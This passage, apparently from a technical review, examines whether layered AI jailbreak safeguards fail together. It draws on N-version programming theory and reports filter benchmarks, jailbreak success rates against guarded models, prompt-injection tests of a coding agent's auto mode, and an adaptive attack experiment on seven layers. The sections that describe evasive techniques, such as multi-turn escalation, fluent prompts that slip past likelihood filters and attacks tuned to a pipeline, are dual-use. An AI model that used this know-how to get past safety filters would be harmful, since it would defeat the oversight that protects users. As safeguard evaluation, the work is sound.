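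Voting still helped a great deal. In a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson gave an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### The argument over the experiment

Knight and Leveson wrote that reply because supporters of N-version programming had attacked the experiment for years. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the method's originators, and from his former students.

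Critics objected that the students had worked too casually, with no required development method, and had therefore produced poor programs. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, where the average failure rate was 0.27. They admitted that this comparison might be unfair, since the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. Critics also said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said that these tests were in addition to the students' own testing and were used only to decide which programs to admit to the experiment. They doubted that more testing would have removed the shared mistakes, because test designers are likely to overlook the same cases as programmers.

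The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment in which six teams produced very few identical faults. But the UCLA researchers counted faults and did not test statistically whether the programs failed together. Knight and Leveson found that programs with quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, could still fail on the same input. The same can happen with filters. If one filter handles a rare language badly and another reads only the first few pages of a long text, their flaws are unrelated, but a long prompt in that language with a harmful request at the end could pass both.

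Neither side had a controlled comparison of development methods, so nobody could show whether a stricter process would have prevented the joint failures. But the evidence favoured Knight and Leveson on independence. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, later analysed 20 programs written by a method much closer to UCLA's and also found that they did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that failures were not independent for the program they studied, and did not say that N-version programming was useless.

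### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why that matters. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible authors whose programs would fail on it. Two randomly chosen authors who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

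chance of joint failure = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term, (average of θ)², would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So programmers can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that tend to fail on the same inputs.

Suppose that no version ever fails on half of the inputs, and each version fails on the other half with probability 0.2. Each version then fails on 10% of inputs overall. Two versions fail together on

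½ × 0² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.02

or 2% of inputs, twice the 1% that independence predicts. The reason is that a failure by one version shows that the input is a hard one, which raises the chance that the other fails from 10% to 20%. All of three versions fail together on 0.4% of inputs instead of 0.1%, and each further version doubles the gap again.

Inputs that get past every possible filter set a minimum failure rate for the whole system. If 1% of harmful prompts look harmless to every filter that anyone might build, adding more filters will not bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

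Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting, using an invented but plausible spread of difficulty in which a single version failed twice in 10,000 runs. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer who assumed independence would use five versions but would need 17. On inputs where more than half of all programmers fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A safeguard stack avoids that particular problem because its layers do not vote.

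Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so an input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B. The chance that a version of each kind fails is then

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

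The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose method A fails only on the first half of the inputs and method B only on the second half, each with probability 0.2. Each still fails 10% of the time, but they never fail on the same input.

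Real methods will rarely complement each other so neatly. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same formula to AI models that write code and AI models that check it, and argues that using separate organisations no longer guarantees different blind spots. Two companies may license the same model, or train different models on much the same public data. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from another source. This comparison is a better basis for choosing a second layer than its supplier's name. Ghanem acknowledges, however, that it is still only a hypothesis that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together.

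### From correlation to the joint miss rate

A tester who has results for two layers on the same harmful prompts does not need to estimate difficulty. For each prompt, the tester records a 1 if a layer misses it and a 0 if the layer catches it. If the layers' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between the two records is ρ, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is the definition of correlation rearranged, so it holds exactly for any two layers. The square root is the product of the two records' standard deviations. In the example with easy and hard inputs, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.1 and the joint rate is 0.02, so ρ is about 0.11.

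Even a correlation that small matters a great deal when the layers are good. With ρ = 0.1 and equal miss rates, the formula gives:

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with ρ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 |

For small, equal miss rates, ρ plays much the same role as the beta factor does for hardware. Cutting both layers' miss rates from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the joint miss rate a hundredfold if the layers were independent, but here the reduction is only about elevenfold.

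A low ρ can be misleading when the layers differ in quality. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, ρ can be at most √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports this limit alongside measured correlations. In the invented test of 1,000 prompts, the filter missed 1% and the model answered 40%, so ρ could not exceed 0.12. At that limit, the model would answer every prompt that the filter missed, even though 0.12 looks close to independence. In the test, the model answered only one of the ten prompts that the filter missed, so ρ was about −0.06.

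The correlation also depends on the prompts. If a tester in the example with easy and hard inputs kept only the hard half, each version would fail on 20% of them, and two would fail together on 4%, the rate expected if they failed independently. So ρ would fall from 0.11 to zero while the joint failure rate doubled. An attacker who avoids prompts that the layers catch easily changes the mixture in the same way. A tester should therefore report the joint miss rate along with ρ, and describe the prompts used to measure both.

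### Repeating the experiment with language models

N-version programming was expensive because it meant paying several teams to write the same program. Language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and two groups of researchers have tested whether those versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) closely repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original missile-defence specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code. They attempted 69 programs using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

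Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages, so asking for a different language did not remove it.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. It worked best against unusual mistakes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. A vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share. Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as strong evidence that the method is useful in practice, which is true for a developer who cannot tell in advance which program is faultless.

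Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many more tasks and got less encouraging results. They selected 224 programming-contest problems that were neither very easy nor nearly impossible. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination, for a total of 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

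For each pair of imperfect programs, they then compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, they should share 1.2 failures on average. Across the problems, an average of 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%.

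Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt hardly helped, even to request an unconventional solution. Mixing models helped most, though the best pair reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that one of the two models reached alone.

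Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. A tester who compared only the failure patterns would have overestimated how different these programs were.

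The comparison with chance treats all tests of one kind as equally hard, so part of the excess in shared failures may come from a few difficult tests rather than from similar reasoning. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such an excess, which weakens redundancy whatever its cause. The figures may also be too pessimistic for newer systems, because the twelve models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest of them failed in ways that least resembled the other models' failures. But several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, so running one good model several times added much less protection than you would expect from its individual scores.

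## Benchmarks: scores for single filters against scores for whole pipelines

Most published figures on AI safeguards come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. Some benchmarks score a single filter, and others test attacks on an unfiltered model. Few test the whole safeguard stack, which researchers often call a pipeline. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that studies of models alone may have overestimated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice.

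### Scoring one filter

A filter benchmark is a component test on labelled texts, which may be users' requests or a model's responses. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful. A common summary, F1, combines two of these:

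F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1, and a filter with either low precision or low recall has a low F1.

Xin and colleagues ran six filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on similar topics, with no jailbreaks. Four of the filters scored as follows:

| Filter | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
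| o3 (a general reasoning model) | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Prompt Guard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| InjecGuard | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Prompt Guard flagged every prompt, which makes it useless for this purpose, yet its F1 is higher than InjecGuard's because half of the test prompts are harmful. Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that Llama Guard keeps the recall and false-alarm rate in the table. It would catch 96 harmful requests and flag 5,994 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 63 would be correct. Its F1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.03.

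Scores also depend on the choice of test texts. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two later versions of Llama Guard on nine public benchmarks and averaged the F1 scores, giving larger benchmarks more weight. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama Guard 3 had a weighted F1 of 68.80 on requests and 65.10 on responses, and Llama Guard 4 had 65.50 and 64.43. Xin and colleagues cite the original Llama Guard from 2023, so the comparison with their 0.95 is inexact, but different test sets probably explain most of the gap.

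F1 also depends on where the tester draws the line between safe and unsafe. Liu and colleagues scored another filter, Qwen3Guard, under both a strict and a loose reading of its labels. For the largest version, switching from the strict to the loose reading raised F1 on requests from 76.46 to 83.72 but lowered it on responses from 81.27 to 79.06.

None of these scores includes the main model, which may refuse a harmful request that the filter misses and might have refused one that the filter catches. A tester has to run the filter with a model to find out how much harm the filter prevents.

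### The same filters around three models

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, did this with Llama Guard 3 and 4. They simulated 132 conversations in which a user pursues a harmful goal over several turns, and 146 in which a harmless goal merely sounds risky. A language model played the user, following a plan but basing each message on the assistant's earlier replies. With the filters screening both messages and replies, their percentages correspond to these counts:

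| Assistant | Filter | Harmful help, of 132 | False refusals, of 146 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 114 | 13 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 34 |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 68 | 46 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56 | 31 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 32 | 48 |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 29 | 61 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 19 | 18 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 16 | 27 |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 16 | 26 |

Llama Guard 3 reduced harmful conversations by 44 for the Llama model but by only three for GPT-5-mini, where it also added nine false refusals. The reduction of three could easily be chance, since the conversations vary from run to run. A developer could not have predicted either result from the filter's F1 of 65 alone.

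The F1 scores also rank the two filters in the wrong order for preventing harm. Llama Guard 4 has a lower F1 than Llama Guard 3 on both requests and responses, but it prevented at least as much harm in every comparison. The difference was clearest when the filters screened only the user's messages to the Llama model. Llama Guard 3 reduced harmful conversations to 81 and raised false refusals to 32, while Llama Guard 4 reduced harmful conversations to 69 and raised false refusals to 49. Which filter was better in that test depends on how a developer weighs harm against false refusals.

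The two sets of results come from different kinds of test. Liu and colleagues scored verdicts on labelled texts, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how whole conversations turned out. When a filter in the second test flagged a message, it only added a warning to the assistant's instructions. The assistant could ignore the warning, so a filter that blocked flagged messages might have prevented more harm. Guo and colleagues also relied on a third filter, WildGuard, to classify conversations as harmful or not. WildGuard makes mistakes too, and its weighted F1 on responses was 77.86 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

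The messages a filter receives also depend on the model it protects. Llama Guard 3 flagged 50% of turns with the Llama model and 19% with GPT-5-mini when it screened only users' messages in the harmful conversations. The plans were the same, but the simulated user reacted to the assistant's replies, so the messages differed.

### Recognising a harmful request and predicting a harmful answer

A filter prevents little harm if it mostly catches requests that the model would have refused. Two studies from 2026 tested for this using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a harmful prompt, than to a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score negative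 cases higher than positive ones. Unlike F1, AUROC requires no threshold and does not depend on how common harmful prompts are.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied a probe that scores a prompt from activity inside Llama-3.1-8B before the model answers. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and one wrapped in a jailbreak template. The probe's AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones was 0.936 on the plain versions and 0.803 on the wrapped ones. Wrapping also raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers from 5% to 27%.

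They then looked only at the 100 wrapped harmful requests and checked whether the 27 successful attacks had higher scores than the 73 failures. The AUROC was 0.220, so successful attacks usually had lower scores. They set a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless prompts, and the resulting filter divided the attacks like this:

| | Attack fails against the model | Attack succeeds against the model | Total |
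|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 31 | 4 | 35 |
| Filter passes | 42 | 23 | 65 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

Of the 35 attacks that the filter blocked, 31 would have failed without it. If the two layers had failed independently, about 18 attacks would have got past both, but 23 did. The correlation between the two layers' misses was about 0.26. The filter still stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded about 2.6 times as often as random blocking with the same false alarm rate would have.

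This reversal does not always happen. When Luo and colleagues compared the same scores with answers from a Mistral model that complied with most plain harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.491, close to chance. Llama Guard's own scores also did no better than chance at picking out the attacks that succeeded against Llama. The labels are uncertain too, because one automated judge counted 27 successes and another counted 14. The AUROC was 0.220 with either set of labels, but the counts are small. There is good evidence that skill at recognising harmful requests need not carry over to predicting harmful answers, but weaker evidence that the ranking generally reverses.

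Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Fujitsu reached a similar conclusion in *Latent Safety Probes*. In one example, a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gave the prompt a score of 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe answers gave it 0.069. Both scores were correct, because the request was harmful but the answer was safe. Across four open models, their best probes had an AUROC of about 0.98 for harmful requests and 0.83 for unsafe answers.

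The AUROC of 0.83 covers a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, which can make it look much better than 0.220. Suppose 27 of 100 harmful requests lead to harmful answers and none of 100 harmless requests do. A detector that separates the two groups perfectly, but does no better than chance at predicting which attacks will succeed, would still have an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting harmful answers. The harmless requests raise the score even though they were never a risk. A tester who wants to know whether a filter adds protection should therefore calculate the AUROC on the harmful requests alone.

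Both groups got much better predictions when they trained probes on what the model did next. Luo and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.930 among the wrapped harmful requests. In a follow-up study, Li and colleagues reached 0.973 among harmful requests to a Llama model. That study also fixed flaws in their older data, such as item numbers that partly revealed the labels. The model therefore contained the predictive information before it answered, but a probe trained to recognise harmful requests did not use it.

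Tests can also overstate a probe's accuracy when only the harmful prompts are disguised. Luo and colleagues applied simple text encodings to the harmful prompts alone, and their probe distinguished them from the harmless ones with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, because the probe had been detecting the encoding rather than the harm.

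### Adding the filters to a jailbreak test

Xin and colleagues tried to measure the whole path from prompt to answer. They ran ten published jailbreak methods against five open models with seven or eight billion parameters and against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer from the unfiltered model. They then ran each of the six filters on the prompts and five of them on the answers, because the sixth reads only prompts.

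For each filter they reported a pass rate, the share of attempts that it did not flag at either point. This includes attempts that the model refused, so the pass rate isn't the attack success rate of the guarded system. But an attack must both get past the filter and produce a harmful answer, so the success rate cannot be higher than either the pass rate or the model's own attack success rate. For GPT-4 Turbo, some of the results were:

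| Attack method | Success against the model alone | Pass rate, OpenAI's moderation filter | Pass rate, Llama Guard | Pass rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 66% | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon | 54% | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| Crescendo | 32% | 22% | 4% | 1% |
| DrAttack | 12% | 43% | 19% | 2% |

Testing the model alone would have greatly overstated the risk from the method called Adaptive. It succeeded 97% of the time against the unfiltered model, but any of these three filters would have stopped every attempt. Adaptive adjusts to the model's refusals and was not designed to get past filters. A prompt tuned only against refusal training can look very strange, and a test of the unfiltered model does not penalise that. Xin and colleagues found that methods with more emphasis on natural-sounding prompts got past some of the filters more often.

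DrAttack shows that a filter's pass rate can overstate how often the whole system fails. OpenAI's filter let through 43% of the attempts, but the model gave harmful answers to only 12% of all attempts. The filter and model together would have failed between zero and 12% of the time, depending on how many of the successful attempts the filter caught.

Xin and colleagues concluded that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. Prompt Guard makes that result easy to achieve, because it also flagged every harmless prompt. The results for o3 are better evidence, because it let through no more than 6% of attempts for any attack on GPT-4 Turbo while flagging 14% of harmless prompts. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, which is a lot for a busy service, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. A developer also has to choose a filter before the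 attack arrives and can't pick the best of six afterwards.

The published figures contain some errors. For one attack on GPT-4o, they list Prompt Guard as flagging 99% of the prompts but letting 29% of the attempts through, which is impossible. Small differences between filters therefore deserve little weight, but such errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 97% to zero with three different filters.

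### When the attacker prepares for the filters

All ten methods came from earlier research, and most were designed to attack only the model. Someone attacking a real service can take the filters into account. McKenzie and colleagues reported at the 2026 AAAI conference that attacks built for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline where standard attacks had a 0% success rate.

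Two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also differed sharply in the summer of 2026. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks actions so that the user does not have to. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

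That result is weak evidence about the classifier. With auto mode switched off, Anthropic's latest models still resisted nearly every attack, and the average attack success rate was 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. The classifier could have been broken without visibly changing the result, a problem called masking. Trajectory Labs could measure a larger effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without an automatic check on the model's actions and 5.83% with one.

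Anthropic's classifier looked worse in component tests. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. In a separate study, it missed 11% of dangerous commands. These tests used different cases from the prompt-injection test, so multiplying the miss rates would not give a valid joint rate, but they reveal failures that the zero in that test could not.

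Trajectory Labs also used a fixed attack set, which had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, a model older than the ones it tested. On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Rehberger published an attack aimed at Claude Code itself, with Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant succeeded in three and four of five. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic said auto mode had behaved as designed.

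Three successes in five runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Rehberger warned against treating his results as a general attack success rate. The figures also measure something different from the earlier result of zero, because Trajectory Labs averaged over many scenarios, while Rehberger repeated attacks he had developed for this target. Both results can be correct, but neither measures how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

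Both were end-to-end tests of the same model in the same mode. An end-to-end test covers the whole system, but testers can differ in how hard they try to break it. Anyone reporting an end-to-end attack success rate of zero therefore needs to state who designed the attacks, which system they practised on, and whether they could revise an attack after it failed.

Even an attacker who is not an expert can get more harmful help by spreading a request over several turns. When Guo and colleagues put each harmful goal into a single message, the unfiltered Llama model gave harmful help in 13 of 132 cases. When the simulated user pursued the same goals over several turns, the model did so in 114. For GPT-5-mini, the number rose from zero to 19.

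### What still holds against a new attacker

A successful attack remains evidence of a weakness until someone changes the system, even if later attackers use other methods. The result of a failed attack is less useful over time because it provides little evidence about attacks the tester did not try.

False-refusal rates also remain fairly reliable. People with harmless requests do not rewrite them to defeat a filter, so the nine extra false refusals that Llama Guard 3 caused with GPT-5-mini don't depend on who is attacking. The number would change if the mix of ordinary requests changed, or if the developer responded to a new attack by making the filter stricter.

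Adding a filter that only blocks, without loosening any other layer, cannot make a failed prompt succeed. This is true for any attacker, because an attack must get through every layer to succeed. But the drop from 97% to zero applies to one set of prompts, and a developer cannot assume the same reduction for prompts written with the filter in mind.

Even among fixed attacks, the ranking of filters depends on which attacks are used and how the results are combined. On GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's moderation filter let through 38% of TAP attempts and InjecGuard 67%. With CodeChameleon, OpenAI's filter let through 47% and InjecGuard none. Averaged over the two attacks, InjecGuard would rank first, letting through about 34% against 43% for OpenAI's filter. But an attacker who knew which filter was in place would choose the attack it handled worse, and InjecGuard would then let through 67% and OpenAI's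 filter 47%.

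## An experiment on seven jailbreak safeguards, apart and assembled

A fair comparison between single layers and a whole stack needs an attacker who adapts to each arrangement. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such a comparison on seven layers. They attacked the layers one at a time, then in combination, and checked whether the single-layer results predicted the combined ones.

### The layers, the models and the attack

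The stack protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. Its layers, in the order in which they act on a request, were:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing passages that the main model finds very improbable, such as gibberish |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts whose text looks statistically odd, without using any model |
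| Middle probe | Reads activity halfway through the main model and blocks prompts that look harmful |
| Early probe | Does the same near the start of the main model |
| Guard model | A separate model that classifies the prompt, and later the answer |
| Priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes the main model readier to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Garbles some characters in four copies of the prompt, has the main model respond to each, and returns a refusal or an answer according to the majority |

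The filters, the probes and the guard model can only block, while the priming prompt and the aggregator change what the main model receives.

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model on purpose, because nobody can measure whether two layers fail together if the layers never fail. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, which refuses much more readily.

The harmful requests were the 100 "behaviours" in JailbreakBench, a public test set. For each behaviour, an automated search repeatedly rewrote the text around the request, using full knowledge of whichever layers were in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each search three times from different random starting points, which gave 300 attempts per arrangement. They counted an attempt as a breach if the final output was a harmful answer. A language model graded each distinct answer five times, and they used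 the majority verdict. The grader refused to judge 240 of about 8,000 answers, so a model from another developer judged those and found 167 harmful.

The search breached the unfiltered model on 74% of attempts. The rate was 3% with the guard model and 65% with the aggregator. With each of the other five layers, it stayed between 72% and 75%, which is no measurable change.

Those five layers did work against some attacks. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a fixed string of strange text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts that the search had produced to get past it. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests, but none of the 300 rewritten versions. A developer who had tested these two layers only on the easier prompts would have thought both worked very well.

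### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things a tester might mean by asking whether layers fail together. Suppose filter A blocks every French prompt, filter B blocks every English prompt, and the model behind them will answer anything.

Co-vulnerability is the share of behaviours for which an attacker can get past each layer separately, using a different prompt for each layer. The attacker writes in English to get past A and in French to get past B. Both attacks work for all 100 behaviours, so co-vulnerability is 100%.

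Co-failure is the share of prompts that get past both layers when both receive the same prompt. In this example it is zero, because B catches every English prompt and A catches every French one. The formula that links a joint miss rate to a correlation applies only to co-failure, since it assumes both layers receive the same prompts.

The assembled stack's attack success rate, measured against both filters at once, is also zero if the attacker knows only English and French. If the attacker also knows Spanish, which neither filter blocks, the rate is 100%. Separate attacks on A and B would not have revealed this, because English and French had already worked and the attacker had no reason to try a third language.

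Co-vulnerability can also be too low. A search with limited time might beat A only on behaviours 1 to 50 and B only on behaviours 51 to 100, which makes co-vulnerability zero. Yet all 100 successful prompts might get past both filters, making co-failure on those prompts 100%. So none of the three quantities is a reliable upper or lower limit on another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that they made this easy mistake in an earlier version of their paper, which measured co-vulnerability but described it as layers failing on the same inputs.

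### Predicted and measured breach rates

To predict how a stack would perform, they counted a behaviour as breached only if the separate searches had succeeded against every one of its layers. Then they attacked the assembled stack. On Vicuna, the results were:

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
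| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle probe and early probe | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, so adding the weaker layer would have given a developer no measurable benefit.

The six-layer stack was somewhat better than its parts. The search breached it on 57.3% of behaviours, compared with 64.7% for the aggregator alone. But the rate predicted from the component tests was 47.3%, so the stack achieved less than half the predicted improvement. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the stack (51–62%) and the aggregator (59–70%) overlap.

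The full stack allowed 2.3% of attempts and the guard model alone allowed 3.0%, a difference of two breaches in 300 attempts. That difference is too small to show whether the other six layers added any protection. The result is also a clear case of masking, because the 2.3% does not show that five of the layers did nothing against this attack.

In the five stacks without the guard model, the measured rate exceeded the prediction in all three runs, 15 comparisons in total. This consistency is better evidence than the published p-values, which are probably too small because the statistical tests treat three runs on the same 100 behaviours as 300 separate observations. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack again did worse than predicted (6.3% against a predicted 1.3%) and no better than the priming prompt alone (5.3%). The search never breached the full stack on Llama-2.

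The earlier version of the paper found the opposite error. It predicted a breach rate of 19% for the same six layers, but the direct attack succeeded on none of the 100 behaviours because the search could not find a prompt that passed all the input checks. The revision used different filter thresholds and three runs instead of one. Developers therefore can't assume that a prediction from component tests will always be too optimistic.

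### Luck in the search

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and measured rates to interactions between the layers. Interactions are unlikely to be the main reason for the likelihood and token-anomaly filters, because these two layers almost never block a prompt and so have little opportunity to interact. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 attack prompts to every layer, the likelihood filter blocked none and the token-anomaly filter blocked seven.

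A simpler explanation is that the search is partly random. Two runs against the unfiltered model each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, but not on exactly the same ones. The correlation between their results averages 0.620, which means that both runs succeed on about 67% of behaviours:

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

If someone labelled those two runs as tests of two different layers and combined them, they would predict 67% for a stack with no safeguards. The true rate is 74%, so the prediction is seven points too low, about the same shortfall as for the pair of filters.

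Each extra search is another chance to fail through bad luck. Given how much Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that behaviours differ in difficulty, six searches against the unfiltered model would all succeed on only about half of the behaviours. The 47.3% predicted for the six-layer stack is therefore close to what six layers that did nothing would have produced. Whatever the cause of the gap, developers should not combine the results of separate attacks on single layers and treat them as a forecast for the stack.

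### Apparent shared weaknesses

The same randomness gives a baseline for deciding whether two layers share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation between breaches for each of the 21 pairs of layers. In the 15 pairs without the guard model, it ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Taken alone, these figures suggest that very different safeguards share many weaknesses.

The baseline correlation of 0.620 comes from a model with no safeguards, so it cannot reflect shared blind spots. Only five of the pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons behind the baseline varied much more than that, from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair was clearly more alike than two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, but a low correlation means little when one layer's miss rate is so much smaller than the other's.

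Most of the agreement arises because some harmful answers are easier to get out of Vicuna than others. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programmers and difficult inputs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often jailbreaks succeeded against the unfiltered model on each behaviour, the average correlation in the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%.

The experiment therefore cannot show that the similarity comes from how the safeguards work, though this does not mean the layers are independent. The correlations also do not give developers a useful ranking for choosing a second layer.

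The baseline needs several runs. On Llama-2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.504, but the third correlated with them at only 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, Llama-2 had seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna, because no pair of safeguards exceeded 0.504. The attack breached the unfiltered Llama-2 on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, so a few different outcomes were enough to change the correlation substantially. Yang, who studied checks on agents' actions, quotes correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from the earlier version of the paper, which had no such baseline.

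### Layers that change nothing

The 800 shared prompts measured co-failure directly. They were the final prompts from eight searches, one against each layer and one against the unfiltered model, and every layer received all of them:

| Layer | Prompts blocked | Unfiltered model's own response returned | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
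| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Aggregator | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

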